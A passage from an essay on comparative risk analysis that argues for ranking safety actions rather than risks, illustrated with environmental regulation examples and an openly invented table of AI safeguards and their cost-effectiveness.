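A dollar spent on the largest risk prevents the least harm, perhaps because companies have already bought the cheap protections against it. The ranking also changes as the official spends. If each further $10 million spent on C prevents half as much harm as the last, the third $10 million prevents $20 million of harm, no more than the first $10 million spent on B.

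In the book's best-known comparison, the United States was spending at least $6 billion a year on hazardous waste sites, which were probably causing fewer than 500 cancer deaths a year, and about $100 million on indoor radon, which may have caused as many as 20,000. That is $12 million for each potential victim of hazardous waste and $5,000 for each potential victim of radon. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending per victim doesn't show how many lives another million dollars would save in either programme.

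Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, objects more generally that uneven costs don't prove bad priorities. A lawyer who cares equally about two clients may spend far more time on one's antitrust case than on the other's simple divorce because the antitrust case is harder. An agency that wants to protect everyone to the same standard will also spend more where protection is difficult. This is a fair reply to critics who infer an agency's priorities from its costs, but it doesn't help an official decide where to spend the next dollar.

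In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt points out another advantage of ranking actions. Listing the components of air pollution separately can change where they rank, but it does not change the effect of a particular filter. Hammitt also notes that people can agree on a ranking of actions without agreeing on a ranking of risks, because they may value different things about the same action.

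The official still has to measure the harm prevented, so the disagreement about measures returns. But a safeguard that helps with several risks can also do well on several measures at once. Here are four invented safeguards that cost $100 million each, with the reductions in billions of dollars:

| Safeguard | Effect | Expected loss | Average of the worst 1% | Income-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
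| Stronger login checks | Cuts A by 6% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tighter containment of models | Cuts B by 6% | 0.30 | 30.00 | 0.30 |
| Human review of refusals | Cuts C by 8% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Outside testing and incident reports | Cuts A, B and C by 5% each | 0.95 | 25.70 | 1.55 |

Outside testing beats login checks and human review on all three measures, so an official can rule out buying either of those first without deciding which risk is worst. The remaining choice is between testing and containment, and it depends on how much weight to give the worst 1% of outcomes.

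Actions taken to reduce one risk can also make others worse. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996) reviews several examples, including a proposal to put less chlorine in drinking water, which would reduce the risk of cancer but probably increase waterborne disease by more. Published incident reports about AI could similarly teach attackers new methods. If they turned the 5% cut in security losses into a 5% rise, the testing programme would increase total expected loss by $50 million, though it would still reduce the average loss in the worst 1% of cases by $24.7 billion.

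The most serious drawback is that an official must estimate what each action costs, how well it works and what else it affects, as well as the size of the risk. Driesen gives the example of a US law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to weigh costs and benefits before restricting toxic substances. Industry resisted providing data, a court overturned the agency's ban on asbestos, and the agency regulated only a handful of the more than 10,000 substances that might have needed it.

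Hammitt suggests ranking risks as a shortcut when the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce. Nobody knows whether this is true of AI risks, because there is little evidence on what safety spending achieves. A ranking of actions, rather than risks, could easily put login checks above containment, because a company can measure the effects of login checks but mostly has to guess those of containment.

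An official can at least check how wrong a guess would have to be to change the ranking. In the table, outside testing cuts each risk by 5%. If the true figure were below about 4.1%, human review would rank above outside testing on income-weighted loss. If it were below about 3.2%, login checks would also rank above outside testing on expected loss.
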